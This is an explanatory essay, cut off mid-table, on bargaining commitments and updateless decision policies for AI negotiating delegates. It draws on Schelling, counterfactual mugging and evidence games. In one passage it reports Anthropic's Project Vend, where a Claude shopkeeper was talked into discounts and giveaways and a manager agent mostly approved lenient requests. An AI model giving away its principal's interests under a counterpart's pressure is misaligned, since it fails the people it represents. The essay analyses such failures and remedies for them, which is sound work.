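# Updateless policies as an alternative to refusing to listen in AI negotiation

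## Commitment through a delegate and why not listening can help

People and firms often negotiate through a lawyer, a purchasing manager, a union official or, sometimes now, an AI system. The negotiator is the delegate, the person, firm or AI system it represents is the principal, and the other side is the counterpart. A delegate that responds to what the counterpart says can learn useful facts, but it can also be talked into a bad deal. One old remedy is a delegate that does not respond to talk at all. A newer proposal, from decision theory, is an updateless policy, which is a rule fixed before the talks begin that assigns a response to every message the counterpart might send. Updateless policies have to keep the benefits of not listening, so the case for them starts with the older remedy.

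The classic account of why it can pay not to listen comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) set aside the part of bargaining in which two sides look for changes that help both, and studied the part in which more for one means less for the other. Between the lowest price a seller would take and the highest a buyer would pay, there is usually a range of prices that both prefer to no sale. If both know the range, then at any price inside it, at least one side would have accepted a worse price rather than lose the sale, and the other side knows this. Reasoning about what each side would accept therefore can't determine a price. Schelling argued that one side can settle the matter by becoming unable to give way. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

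His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. Suppose instead that the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. A seller who can see this accepts $16,000, though Schelling allows that he might be angry enough to keep the house out of spite. The buyer gets his price because the bet makes him worse off at every price above $16,000, even though it makes him better off at none.

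The bet gives the buyer a commitment, a restriction on one's own later choices that holds even when breaking it would be advantageous. A buyer who sincerely intends to stop at $16,000, but would pay $19,000 once the seller refused, has no commitment. Credibility is how strongly the counterpart believes that a party will keep its commitment. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, later put commitments, threats and promises into one general form, in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of his own payoffs.

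Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that timing makes credibility hard to get. A threat or promise is useful because it influences what the other side does beforehand. Once the other side has acted, the party that made the threat or promise often has no reason left to carry it out, and the other side can foresee this. Myerson also argues that this problem did much to shape later game theory. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the theory of games without binding agreements in the 1960s and 1970s, credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

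### Delegates with fixed instructions

Few buyers can arrange a bet like that one, but many can send a delegate. Schelling imagines a buyer whose board of directors has authorized him to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more". The board cannot meet again for several months, the buyer cannot exceed his authority, and the seller knows all this. The buyer then gets his price, provided the seller has not already committed himself to a higher one.

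According to Schelling, a delegate can help in two ways. First, the principal can give the delegate instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided the counterpart can see this. His extreme case is a messenger who carries an offer so far from home that no new instructions can reach him before time runs out. Second, the principal can hand the matter to someone with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than the motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. In a small game in Schelling's 1960 book, a player irreversibly gives his last move to a third party, pays that party out of his own winnings, and still ends up with 3 instead of 1. Economists have since developed this idea into a literature on strategic delegation. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper in that literature,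 treats an agent with irreversible instructions as itself the commitment device.

These commitments have a weakness, which Schelling found in his own example of the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The bet then only moves the negotiation to a different person. Similarly, if the counterpart can telephone a delegate's principal and ask for new instructions, the delegate's limits hold only as long as the principal refuses to change them.

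In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic put a version of its language model Claude in charge of a small office shop. During the first phase, Anthropic reported, customers talked the shopkeeper into numerous discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. For the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager, partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. An approval step like this protects the principal only if the approver is harder to persuade than the delegate, and here the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, was not much harder to persuade.

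Putting the principal out of reach is not enough either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bargained over real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Each model relied on an interview held beforehand and could not consult its principal once trading began. In the run that determined who got what, the models struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Like Schelling's messenger, they could not reach their principals, but they haggled instead of carrying a single offer. One asked $75 for an old folding bicycle, received a bid of $55 and settled at $65. Some participants had told their delegates to bargain aggressively. Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received after adjusting for their higher asking prices. Anthropic does not attribute this to poor instruction-following. A plausible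 explanation is that "negotiate hard" rules out no particular deal, so it is not a commitment in the sense above. The models in both experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may well hold out better.

### Being unavailable for messages

A party can also make itself hard to reach. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Whoever first attaches them to an offer wins, because the other party can only take it or leave it. He then supposes that the parties bargain by letter. A vow binds its author on signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both can therefore vow to hold to incompatible terms before either hears from the other, and then no sale takes place. In this setting, a party who cannot receive messages may have the advantage, provided the other party knows this, because news of the other's vow can never deter him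 from making his own.

Schelling gives many examples of this kind. A racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he never finds at home. A firm that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency is no longer available to hear its debtors' pleas or threats. A wife arguing with her husband by telephone over where to have dinner wins by saying where she is going and hanging up. Communication can also be blocked on only some subjects. If trade negotiators are instructed to discuss cheese and automobiles and forbidden even to take notice of other goods, the other side cannot use a threat about a third tariff. *Credibility*, a set of course notes on Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff's book *Thinking Strategically*, lists cutting off communication among eight ways to build credibility, alongside the use of "mandated agents".

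According to Schelling, not listening helps only under two conditions. First, the counterpart has to know that its messages will not get through. If it wrongly thinks they will, it may commit itself to a threat that nobody hears and then have to carry it out, which hurts both sides. Second, the listener has to be unreachable before the counterpart commits itself to the threat. Being out of town does no good once the messenger is on his way with it.

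Deafness here means responding in the same way whatever the counterpart says, either because messages do not reach the delegate or because the delegate ignores them. Ignoring them is more natural for an AI delegate, since it can read every message without letting any of them affect its offers. Whether a counterpart would believe that the delegate is ignoring its messages is a separate problem.

A deaf delegate also cannot be argued out of a commitment. Schelling points out that a pledge may lose its force if one party shows the other that he is not really bound, or that a key word in the pledge is ambiguous. A union that has vowed to tie wages to "productivity" can find itself debating what productivity means. Language models read instructions written in ordinary words, which gives a counterpart plenty of ambiguity to exploit.

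### The argument for deafness, step by step

The reasoning behind these cases runs roughly as follows.

1. A delegate that responds to messages will accept worse terms after some messages than after others.
2. The counterpart knows this, or suspects it.
3. Talk costs the counterpart little, so it looks for the messages that lead to the worse terms, and holds out while it looks.
4. If the delegate responds in the same way to every message, and the counterpart knows that too, there is nothing to look for. The counterpart can only take the offer or leave it.

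So a principal can do better with a delegate that ignores messages than with one that attends to them.

Even a delegate with perfect judgment will give way to a counterpart whose last word is "this price or no deal", because at that point giving way is the better choice. Better training would not change this, though it might help with a delegate like the shopkeeper in Project Vend, which gave in to flimsy arguments.

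The first step is weaker because it doesn't distinguish messages that only apply pressure from those containing true information that the principal would want the delegate to act on. A delegate that refuses to listen receives neither kind, and how much harm this does depends on the case.

### A buyer, a supplier and one part

Take a buyer who values a part at 100 and sends a delegate to the only supplier. The part costs the supplier 20 to make with probability 3/4, and 70 with probability 1/4. The supplier knows its cost, while the buyer and the delegate know only the odds. If there is no deal, each side gets zero. A supplier who is indifferent between selling and not selling accepts. (In practice the buyer could add a cent.)

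Suppose first that the delegate has no commitment and always does whatever is best from that point on. If the supplier makes a final demand of 95, the delegate accepts, because accepting gains the buyer 5 and refusing gains nothing. Announcing a limit of 20 beforehand would not have helped, because the supplier can see that the delegate would still have no reason to turn down 5.

Now suppose the delegate cannot hear the supplier and always offers 20, and the supplier learns this before making any demand. (If the supplier had already committed to 95, they would reach no deal.) Demanding 95 gets the supplier nothing. If its cost is 20, it sells, and the buyer gains 80. If its cost is 70, it would lose 50 on the sale, so it refuses. The buyer gains 80 in three cases out of four, or 60 on average.

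A deaf delegate could instead offer 70. Either kind of supplier accepts that, so the buyer always gains 30. No other fixed offer is worth considering. Nobody sells for less than 20, an offer between 20 and 70 pays more than 20 without attracting the high-cost supplier, and an offer above 70 pays more than either kind needs. If the supplier's cost is 20 with probability *q*, offering 20 gains the buyer 80*q* on average, which is more than 30 whenever *q* is above 3/8. Here *q* is 3/4, so the buyer prefers to offer 20.

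| Delegate | Buyer's gain if cost is 20 | Buyer's gain if cost is 70 | Buyer's average gain | Supplier's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, faces a demand of 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 62.5 |
| Deaf, offers only 20 | 80 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Deaf, offers only 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 37.5 |

Deafness at 20 is worth twelve times as much to the buyer as having no commitment. But the zero in the middle row is a real loss, because when the supplier's cost is 70, the trade does not happen even though the part is worth 30 more to the buyer than it costs to make. Schelling himself notes that a party can commit to a position beyond what the other side is able to concede. Here that happens one time in four, for an average loss of 7.5 that goes to neither side. The combined gains of buyer and supplier are therefore 60 in this row, compared with 67.5 in each of the other two.

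The high-cost supplier may even have told the delegate, truthfully, that the part costs 70 to make. The buyer would have wanted to know this, since paying 70 would still have left a gain of 30, but the deaf delegate repeats its offer of 20 and loses the deal. A delegate that simply believed such statements would also do badly, because a supplier with a cost of 20 would then say the same thing and collect 70. Offering 70 to everyone saves the trade with the high-cost supplier, but overpays by 50 in the three cases out of four where 20 would have been enough. Can a delegate hear the supplier's reason, act on it when it is good, and still give the supplier nothing to gain by pushing?

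## What an updateless policy is

The buyer can attempt this with a policy, which decision theorists define as a function that assigns a response to every message the delegate could receive. A message can be any observation, such as a demand, a set of accounts or a long silence. The delegate listens to everything and gives the response the policy assigns. One policy is "offer 20 whatever the supplier says". Another is "offer 70 if the supplier says the part costs 70 to make, and otherwise offer 20".

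A policy is updateless if the principal picks it because it has the highest expected value under the prior, which is the set of beliefs the principal holds before the talks. The delegate then follows that policy even if what it hears makes another response look better. An updateful delegate instead chooses at each moment based on its current beliefs.

### The value of a policy

The value of a policy *f* is

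*V*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, *f*, *c*(*w*, *f*))

Here *w* stands for one way the world might be, such as the supplier's cost being 70, and *P*(*w*) is its probability under the prior. The term *c*(*w*, *f*) is what the counterpart does in that world, including which messages it sends, when facing a delegate that follows *f*. *U* is what the principal gains from the result, and Σ sums over every *w*. The updateless choice is the policy with the highest *V*(*f*).

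It is easy to leave out the term *c*(*w*, *f*) and get the wrong answer. For example, a policy might offer 70 to a supplier who says its cost is 70, and 20 to any other. If every supplier told the truth whatever the policy, the buyer would gain 80 in three cases out of four and 30 in the fourth, or 67.5 on average. But a low-cost supplier who knows the policy will also say its cost is 70, so the delegate pays 70 every time and the buyer gains only 30.

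The same calculation shows why an updateless delegate rejects a demand for 95. A policy of accepting any price below 100 is worth 5, because a supplier that knows about the policy will demand 95. A policy of refusing every demand and offering 20 is worth 60. An updateful delegate never compares the two policies, because it chooses after the demand has been made and takes it as given.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the delegate has to depart from ordinary choice in two ways. It has to evaluate whole policies instead of single acts, and do so without first updating on what it has observed. Evaluating policies isn't enough by itself, because a delegate that compared them after taking the demand for 95 as given would find that every policy of refusing leaves it 5 worse off.

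The counterpart's behavior should depend on the delegate's policy, not on the response the delegate ends up making. If a supplier's demand depended on the response, and the response depended on the demand, the description would be circular. It could even contradict itself, because a delegate could follow a rule that falsifies every prediction about it. A policy specifies a response to each possible demand before anyone makes one, so the supplier can react to it without circularity.

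### Counterfactual mugging

In the supplier example, refusing 95 costs nothing if everything goes to plan, because a supplier that knows the policy never asks for 95. In a harder case from decision theory, called counterfactual mugging, following the best policy loses money half the time.

A predictor that is honest and very good at foreseeing choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. (Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which introduced the problem, has the sides of the coin the other way round and a prize of $10,000.)

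Before the toss, being an agent who pays has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100, or $450, while being an agent who refuses has an expected value of $0. But if the coin lands heads, the agent knows when the predictor asks for $100 that it will get nothing back for paying, now or later.

Under either of the two best-known decision theories, an agent refuses to pay at that point. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it brings about, and paying on heads doesn't bring about a prize. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence of, and once an agent has seen heads, paying is no evidence of a prize. Yet *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared, points out that an agent of either kind would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads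 because it still uses its prior, in which heads and tails each have a probability of one half.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability *a*. The agent who pays then gains $500*a* − $50 on average, and the agent who refuses gains $500(1 − *a*), since the predictor sometimes rewards it by mistake. Paying is better whenever *a* is above 0.55. If the predictor is only guessing, the agent who pays ends up $50 worse off on average than the agent who refuses. The argument for the policy therefore requires that the other party can predict what the agent would do at least somewhat better than chance.

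People's intuitions about the problem differ and depend on its wording. According to LessWrong's summary, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people agree to pay if they imagine living around a predictor that makes such offers all the time. Nesov pointed out that the forum's maxim that rationalists should win could be read as advice not to pay.

### From Dai's post to functional decision theory

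*Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, dates Nesov's post to March 2009 and the first description of updateless decision theory to August of that year. That description was Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name. Dai asked what decision procedure an AI should run, given that it has access to its own source code. He treated the world as a large program that runs the AI's program at various points. When the AI receives an input, it considers each output it could give, works out how the large program would run if it gave that output on that input, and chooses the output with the best expected result.

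The AI in this design never explicitly updates its beliefs. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the program for the tails world contains a predictor that examines how the AI would respond to "heads". The AI's output on "heads" therefore affects both worlds, and the AI takes both effects into account when it chooses. Dai left open the large problems of how the AI should estimate the consequences of computations it can't carry out and how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

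Dai's original version chose one output for the one input received, and he later changed it to choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. In the revised one, the value of a mapping *f* is

*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

where *E* is one complete history of how the programs that make up the world might run, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the AI implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how good the history is. The AI does this calculation before it looks at any input, and afterwards only has to apply the best mapping. *M* combines what the formula for *V*(*f*) above keeps apart, the prior and the counterpart's reaction.

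In a negotiation, the principal has to choose the delegate's responses to all possible claims together. Whether the delegate should offer 70 to a supplier that claims a cost of 70 depends on what it would offer if the same supplier claimed 20, because the supplier compares the two offers before deciding which cost to claim.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, called this approach policy selection and described it as one of two ideas behind Dai's theory. They noted that the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for making decisions by choosing overall policies, and that in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's.

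In one example that is close to a negotiation, an AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has read its source code can release a virus that will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than letting the market crash, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher foresees that too and doesn't release the virus, so the agent keeps its money. The agent can read the researcher's messages instead of blocking them, as long as it would still refuse to pay.

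Policy selection does not cover every variant of the case. If the researcher copied the agent's code before the agent could bind itself, a causal reasoner sees no point in binding itself, because nothing it does can alter the copy the researcher uses for the prediction. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that selects policies but still reasons causally pays in this variant. To refuse, it has to treat its own decision and the copy's decision as outputs of the same algorithm, which cannot differ. This was the other idea in Dai's theory, and Soares and Fallenstein conceded that nobody had yet formalized it satisfactorily.

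Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, built a theory around that idea. An agent that follows it asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, given that a predictor may be computing the same function. The paper's equations choose single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies. Their examples include promises as well as threats. In one, a driver finds a traveler dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make him pay, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. A traveler who would see no reason to pay once he was safe cannot honestly say that he will, so she leaves him there. A traveler who does what he would have wanted to commit himself to doing can honestly say that he will pay, so he gets the ride and pays.

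MacDermott and colleagues treat functional decision theory as a combination of updatelessness with an unusual notion of causation, under which a decision affects every copy of the same algorithm. Either part can exist without the other. In many negotiations, a principal needs only the updateless part. If the principal fixes the delegate's policy before the counterpart looks at it, the policy influences the counterpart by ordinary cause and effect, so the open problem about copies doesn't arise.

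### Deafness, precommitment and plans

A deaf delegate also follows a policy, a constant function that assigns the same response to every message. An updateless policy doesn't have to be constant, but it may be if a constant policy has the highest value under the prior.

Precommitting to a single act covers less than an updateless policy does. Schelling's house buyer used a bet with a third party to bind himself on one decision he saw coming. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such commitments take foresight and can use up resources, and that it would be simpler to act at each point as one would have wanted to commit to acting. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes updatelessness as a single general precommitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This commitment can require a delegate to raise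 its offer after some messages and hold firm after others.

A contingent plan can look exactly like an updateless policy on paper. A buyer might write down that he will pay 70 if the supplier shows that its costs are high, and will walk away if the supplier demands 95. But if he reconsiders once the supplier demands 95, he accepts, so the plan never committed him to walking away.

Philosophers who study choices over time distinguish several kinds of planner. A naive chooser makes the plan and fails to foresee that he will abandon it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want at each later point, working backwards from the end, and adopts only plans that he will carry out. He is never inconsistent, but this can reduce what he gains. In the supplier example, he knows from the start that he would accept 95, so he expects to gain 5. In counterfactual mugging, he knows that he would refuse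 on heads, so he expects to gain nothing, and before the toss he would pay up to $450 for a device that forced him to hand over the $100.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it through because it is the plan, even when dropping it would be better for him. This is close to updatelessness, though interpretations of McClennen differ on how close. On the usual reading, a resolute chooser pays after the coin toss only if he resolved to do so beforehand. An updateless agent pays even if it first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed, because it follows the policy that would have been best under its prior. Meacham's slogan for his own theory was "do as you would have bound yourself to do", according to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*.

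A delegate with a written policy acts the same way under resolute and updateless choice in every case the policy covers. The two differ when a message arrives that nobody anticipated. A resolute delegate then has no plan to stick to, while an updateless one still has to work out which response would have been best given the prior.

### The argument against deafness

With these distinctions in place, the case for preferring an updateless policy to a deaf delegate is short.

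1. For a commitment to be credible, the delegate must not choose again by its current beliefs after it hears a message. It need not ignore the message.
2. A delegate that follows a policy fixed in advance does not choose again.
3. A deaf delegate follows a constant policy, and the constant policies are a subset of all policies.

So the best updateless policy does at least as well as the best policy of refusing to listen, provided the counterpart knows which policy the delegate follows and the prior is sound.

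This argument differs from the earlier one for deafness in its claim about credibility. A counterpart facing a responsive policy can still look for the messages that get it the best terms. Against a delegate that chooses afresh, it can get any terms the delegate would rather accept than lose the deal, by making its last word a demand for them. Against a fixed policy, however, it can only choose among responses the principal has already written down, and *V*(*f*) already assumes it will choose the one that suits it best. The principal leaves out any response that would be too damaging to the principal if the counterpart sought it out. Schelling's trade negotiators, who could discuss only cheese and automobiles, worked somewhat like this, since someone else had decided beforehand which topics they could be persuaded on.

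The second premise is true only if the policy settles the response. Suppose one entry is "pay 70 if the supplier makes a convincing case". The delegate must still decide during the talks what counts as convincing, and the supplier can influence that decision as before. An entry that names the evidence required leaves the supplier much less to influence.

Constant policies are a subset of all policies, and the highest value in a set can't be lower than the highest value in part of that set. The best deaf delegate in the supplier example gains the buyer 60 on average, so the best policy of any kind gains at least 60. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that an agent that selects policies can always imitate an updateful agent, which conditions on its observations, because that behavior is itself a policy. The reverse isn't always possible. So, on the same two conditions, the best policy also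 does at least as well as an updateful delegate.

Doing "at least as well" may mean doing no better. The policy of paying 70 to anyone who claims a cost of 70 was worth 30, the same as offering 70 to everyone. To get more than 60, the buyer needs messages that a low-cost supplier cannot send as easily as that claim.

The conclusion depends on both of its conditions. If the counterpart can't tell which policy the delegate follows, it can't react to the policy, and a costly response such as paying on heads has no benefit. The comparison also assumes that the counterpart would know a complicated policy as well as it would know a constant one. "Always offers 20" is probably easier to check than a long list of conditions, and if the counterpart believes only the simple policy, the deaf delegate may do better in practice. *V*(*f*) measures how good a policy looks from the prior, so if the prior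 is badly wrong, the policy that scores highest may actually do worse than a crude fixed offer.

### Learning, and following a plan that now loses

An updateless agent can still learn, despite the name, as an example in Dai's original post shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red. Its score depends on how accurate these probabilities are. The AI looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. That function gives the share of red balls among those left, so the AI predicts 1/2 before any draw and 3/8 after two reds, just as an ordinary learner would. Learning is the best policy here because the AI's policy doesn't affect which balls are drawn.

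Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant of anything, with one exception. On his account, when the agent learns a fact, it responds as its past self would have wanted in that situation, which sometimes means acting as if it hadn't learned the fact. The exception is when a counterpart punishes the agent just for having the information and loses something itself by doing so.

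Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the contrast with a problem about two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes both boxes if it sees both full. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent would pay for a blindfold. Schelling's man who stays away from home so that the racketeer can't threaten him has much the same problem, because he would act on the threat if he heard it. An updateless agent can look into the boxes, or answer the door, and still do what it would have done without looking or answering.

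This answers the objection that updateless agents have to avoid information, but the agent still has to make the difficult choice, in advance and based on its prior, of which facts will change its response. If its prior leads it to treat a true report as a bluff, the agent will hear and understand the report but won't change its response.

Many philosophers have the more basic objection that it is irrational to follow a plan after seeing that it loses. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that the rational choice is to take both transparent boxes, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and that most of those who take both leave with $1,000, but he does not think this makes taking one box rational.

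The philosopher William MacAskill devised a harsher case, which *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells in modified form. An agent must take one of two boxes. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that the agent would take the right box on seeing the bomb. Otherwise, the left box is empty. Taking the right box sets off a glitter bomb, which takes the agent a few hours to clean up. The agent looks and sees a real bomb in the left box. In advance, the better policy is to take the left box, because doing so almost certainly avoids the cleaning and carries only a tiny risk of death. An agent following functional decision theory therefore takes the left box and burns to death, which critics regard as a refutation of the theory.

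Yudkowsky and Soares would reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that recommend their own use. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself now against a choice that will be rational later. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests dropping the dispute about rationality and treating updatelessness as a kind of loyalty to one's past self. This makes the behavior easier to understand but doesn't change the outcome in the bomb case, where the agent still dies.

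A principal doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. Under causal decision theory, an agent pays once the virus is out, but Soares and Fallenstein observe that the theory also favors building agents that refuse. The two camps disagree about what to do after the threat has arrived, but a principal writes the policy before then. It can agree with Schwarz about rational choice and still want an updateless delegate. The dispute matters again if the delegate reasons for itself. An AI delegate that found Schwarz's argument convincing would accept a demand for 95 when it came, and a supplier that expected this would make the demand.

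## Which messages the policy should respond to

Economists call a message cheap talk if anyone can send it at no cost, whether or not it is true. A supplier's statement that a part costs 70 to make is cheap talk. Verifiable evidence, such as a set of audited accounts, is a message that a party can rarely or never send unless it is true. When a counterpart can offer only cheap talk about its costs, the best policy may be one that ignores what it says about them.

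### When the supplier can only talk

In the supplier example, paying 70 to anyone who claims a cost of 70 gains the buyer 30 on average, half of what offering 20 to everyone gains. A more careful policy would make a false claim less profitable. Suppose that after hearing the claim, the delegate buys at 70 with probability *q* (unrelated to the earlier *q*) and otherwise walks away. A high-cost supplier loses nothing by this, since it makes no profit at 70 anyway. A low-cost supplier that makes the claim now earns a profit of 50 with probability *q*, or 50*q* on average. It will admit its low cost only if doing so earns at least as much, so the delegate has to offer it 20 + 50*q*.

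The buyer then gains 80 − 50*q* from a low-cost supplier and 30*q* from a high-cost one. On average that is

3/4 × (80 − 50*q*) + 1/4 × 30*q* = 60 − 30*q*

At *q* = 1/2 the buyer gains 45. The best choice is *q* = 0, which means not responding to the claim at all.

A policy that responds only to claims about cost can gain the buyer at most 60, even if it makes a supplier wait a month for the higher price. This follows from a result in *Price discrimination through communication* (Sher and Vohra, 2015), which studies a seller facing a buyer with a privately known value. That is the supplier example with the roles exchanged. The seller can offer a sale with some probability, which the paper also interprets as a delayed sale or a lower-quality product, but without evidence the seller still does best with one posted price for everybody.

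This result holds only if every supplier wants the same response. Suppose instead that a supplier says it would rather deliver in March than in May, and the buyer has no preference. A supplier that prefers May has no reason to say March, so the delegate can act on the statement without proof.

Talking seems to help real bargainers reach agreement. In May 2016, eBay Germany began to let people attach written messages to their price offers on its desktop site but not on its mobile app. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, by Backus, Blake and colleagues, uses this difference as a natural experiment and finds that negotiations broke down 14 percent less often among the people whom the change led to use messages. The effect took time to appear, apparently because regular traders had to learn what to write. But fewer breakdowns don't necessarily mean better terms for the side that listens.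 In the supplier example, offering 70 to everyone prevents every breakdown but halves the buyer's gain.

### When the supplier can show an invoice

Now suppose a high-cost supplier can show an audited invoice for its materials and a low-cost supplier cannot. The delegate offers 70 to a supplier that shows the invoice and 20 to one that doesn't. The buyer gains 67.5 on average, the same as if every supplier told the truth and 7.5 more than with the deaf delegate. A low-cost supplier gains nothing by holding out, because no message it can send gets it more than 20.

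Few documents are that reliable. Let *f* now stand for the probability that a low-cost supplier can forge the invoice, and assume that it does so whenever it can. The buyer's average gain is

3/4 × [(1 − *f*) × 80 + *f* × 30] + 1/4 × 30 = 67.5 − 37.5*f*

This is above 60 only if *f* is below 0.2. At *f* = 0.1 the buyer gains 63.75, and at *f* = 0.5 it gains 48.75 and would do better with a deaf delegate. At *f* = 1 the invoice is no better than the bare claim, and the gain is 30 again. For an AI delegate, *f* also has to include cases where the delegate mistakes a poor forgery for a real invoice.

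The limit of 0.2 comes from the cost of two mistakes. Turning away a genuine high-cost supplier loses the buyer 30, while paying 70 to a forger loses 50. Since there are three low-cost suppliers for every high-cost one, the second mistake carries five times the weight of the first. The delegate should therefore respond to the invoice only if a high-cost supplier is more than five times as likely to produce it as a low-cost supplier is. If half of the genuine high-cost suppliers have lost their paperwork, the limit on *f* falls to 0.1. (With other odds in the prior, the ratio would be different.)

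Responding only some of the time doesn't help here either. If the delegate bought with probability *q* from a high-cost supplier that has an invoice, the buyer could gain at most 60 + *q*(7.5 − 37.5*f*). This bound is highest at *q* = 1 when *f* is below 0.2, and at *q* = 0 when *f* is above 0.2.

### Rules for a listener who can check a little

A delegate often has to decide what to check as well as what to believe. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider a speaker who always wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener has time to check one of them. For example, a job applicant describes two earlier jobs to an employer who can interview only one of the former bosses. The listener fixes a rule in advance for what to check after each message and when to accept.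 The best rule leads to the fewest wrong decisions, given that the speaker will exploit it.

In one example, each of two facts is a score between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the request deserves acceptance if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can do no better than to check the first score and accept if it is at least 1/2, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the speaker chooses which score the listener checks, and the listener accepts when it is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to one in six, and no other rule does better. The listener needs the higher threshold because the speaker will always point to the better score. With a threshold of 1/2, the error rate would still be a quarter, the same as when ignoring the speaker.

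Checking part of a message isn't always enough. Suppose the two facts are whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the speaker wants to persuade the listener that they differ. The listener can ask for both numbers and check one at random. A speaker whose numbers are equal has to lie about at least one of them, so the listener catches a lie at least half the time. The listener is then wrong in 10 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a listener who accepts every speaker's claim.

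If the speaker instead wants to show that the numbers are the same, the random check does badly. Four speakers in five have unequal numbers, and each can report a matching pair and pass half the time, so the listener is wrong in 40 percent of cases. Although the listener can verify half of every message, its best rule is to refuse everyone without checking, which is wrong in only 20 percent of cases.

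Glazer and Rubinstein explain such cases with the following principle. Suppose one applicant did well in both jobs, and two others each did well in only one, a different job for each. If the employer hires the first applicant after checking one job, then the applicant who did well only in that job could have sent the same message and passed the same check. The probabilities of a mistake across the three applicants must therefore add up to at least one. A listener in this position can choose which applicants to make mistakes about, but can't avoid mistakes altogether.

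### When a listener gains nothing from commitment

Glazer and Rubinstein also found that the listener does not need to be committed to the best rule. Speakers can respond to the rule in a way that is best for them and also leaves the listener with no reason to depart from it. If this held for every negotiation, a delegate could use its judgment about evidence and would have less need for an updateless policy.

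*Evidence Games: Truth and Commitment* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) proves a stronger result for evidence games, in which a sender chooses which of its documents to show and a listener chooses a reward. The sender can hide documents but not invent them. In the paper's example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, while the professor wants as much as possible. Half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30.

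A dean who sets the salary after hearing the professor pays 90 for good news. Professors with bad news hide it, so the dean pays 50 to anyone who stays silent, which is the average worth of the silent professors. A dean who instead announces a salary schedule in advance could separate the professors with bad news from those with no news only by paying more for bad news than for silence, even though the professors with bad news are worth less. This would cost the dean more than the separation is worth, so the best schedule pays the same 90 and 50.

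Hart and colleagues show that the two outcomes are the same whenever seven conditions hold, and that the result can fail if any one of them is dropped. Bargaining over a price violates at least three of these conditions.

| Condition | In the supplier example |
|---|---|
| A sender can always show everything it has | Holds, unless a confidentiality agreement forbids it |
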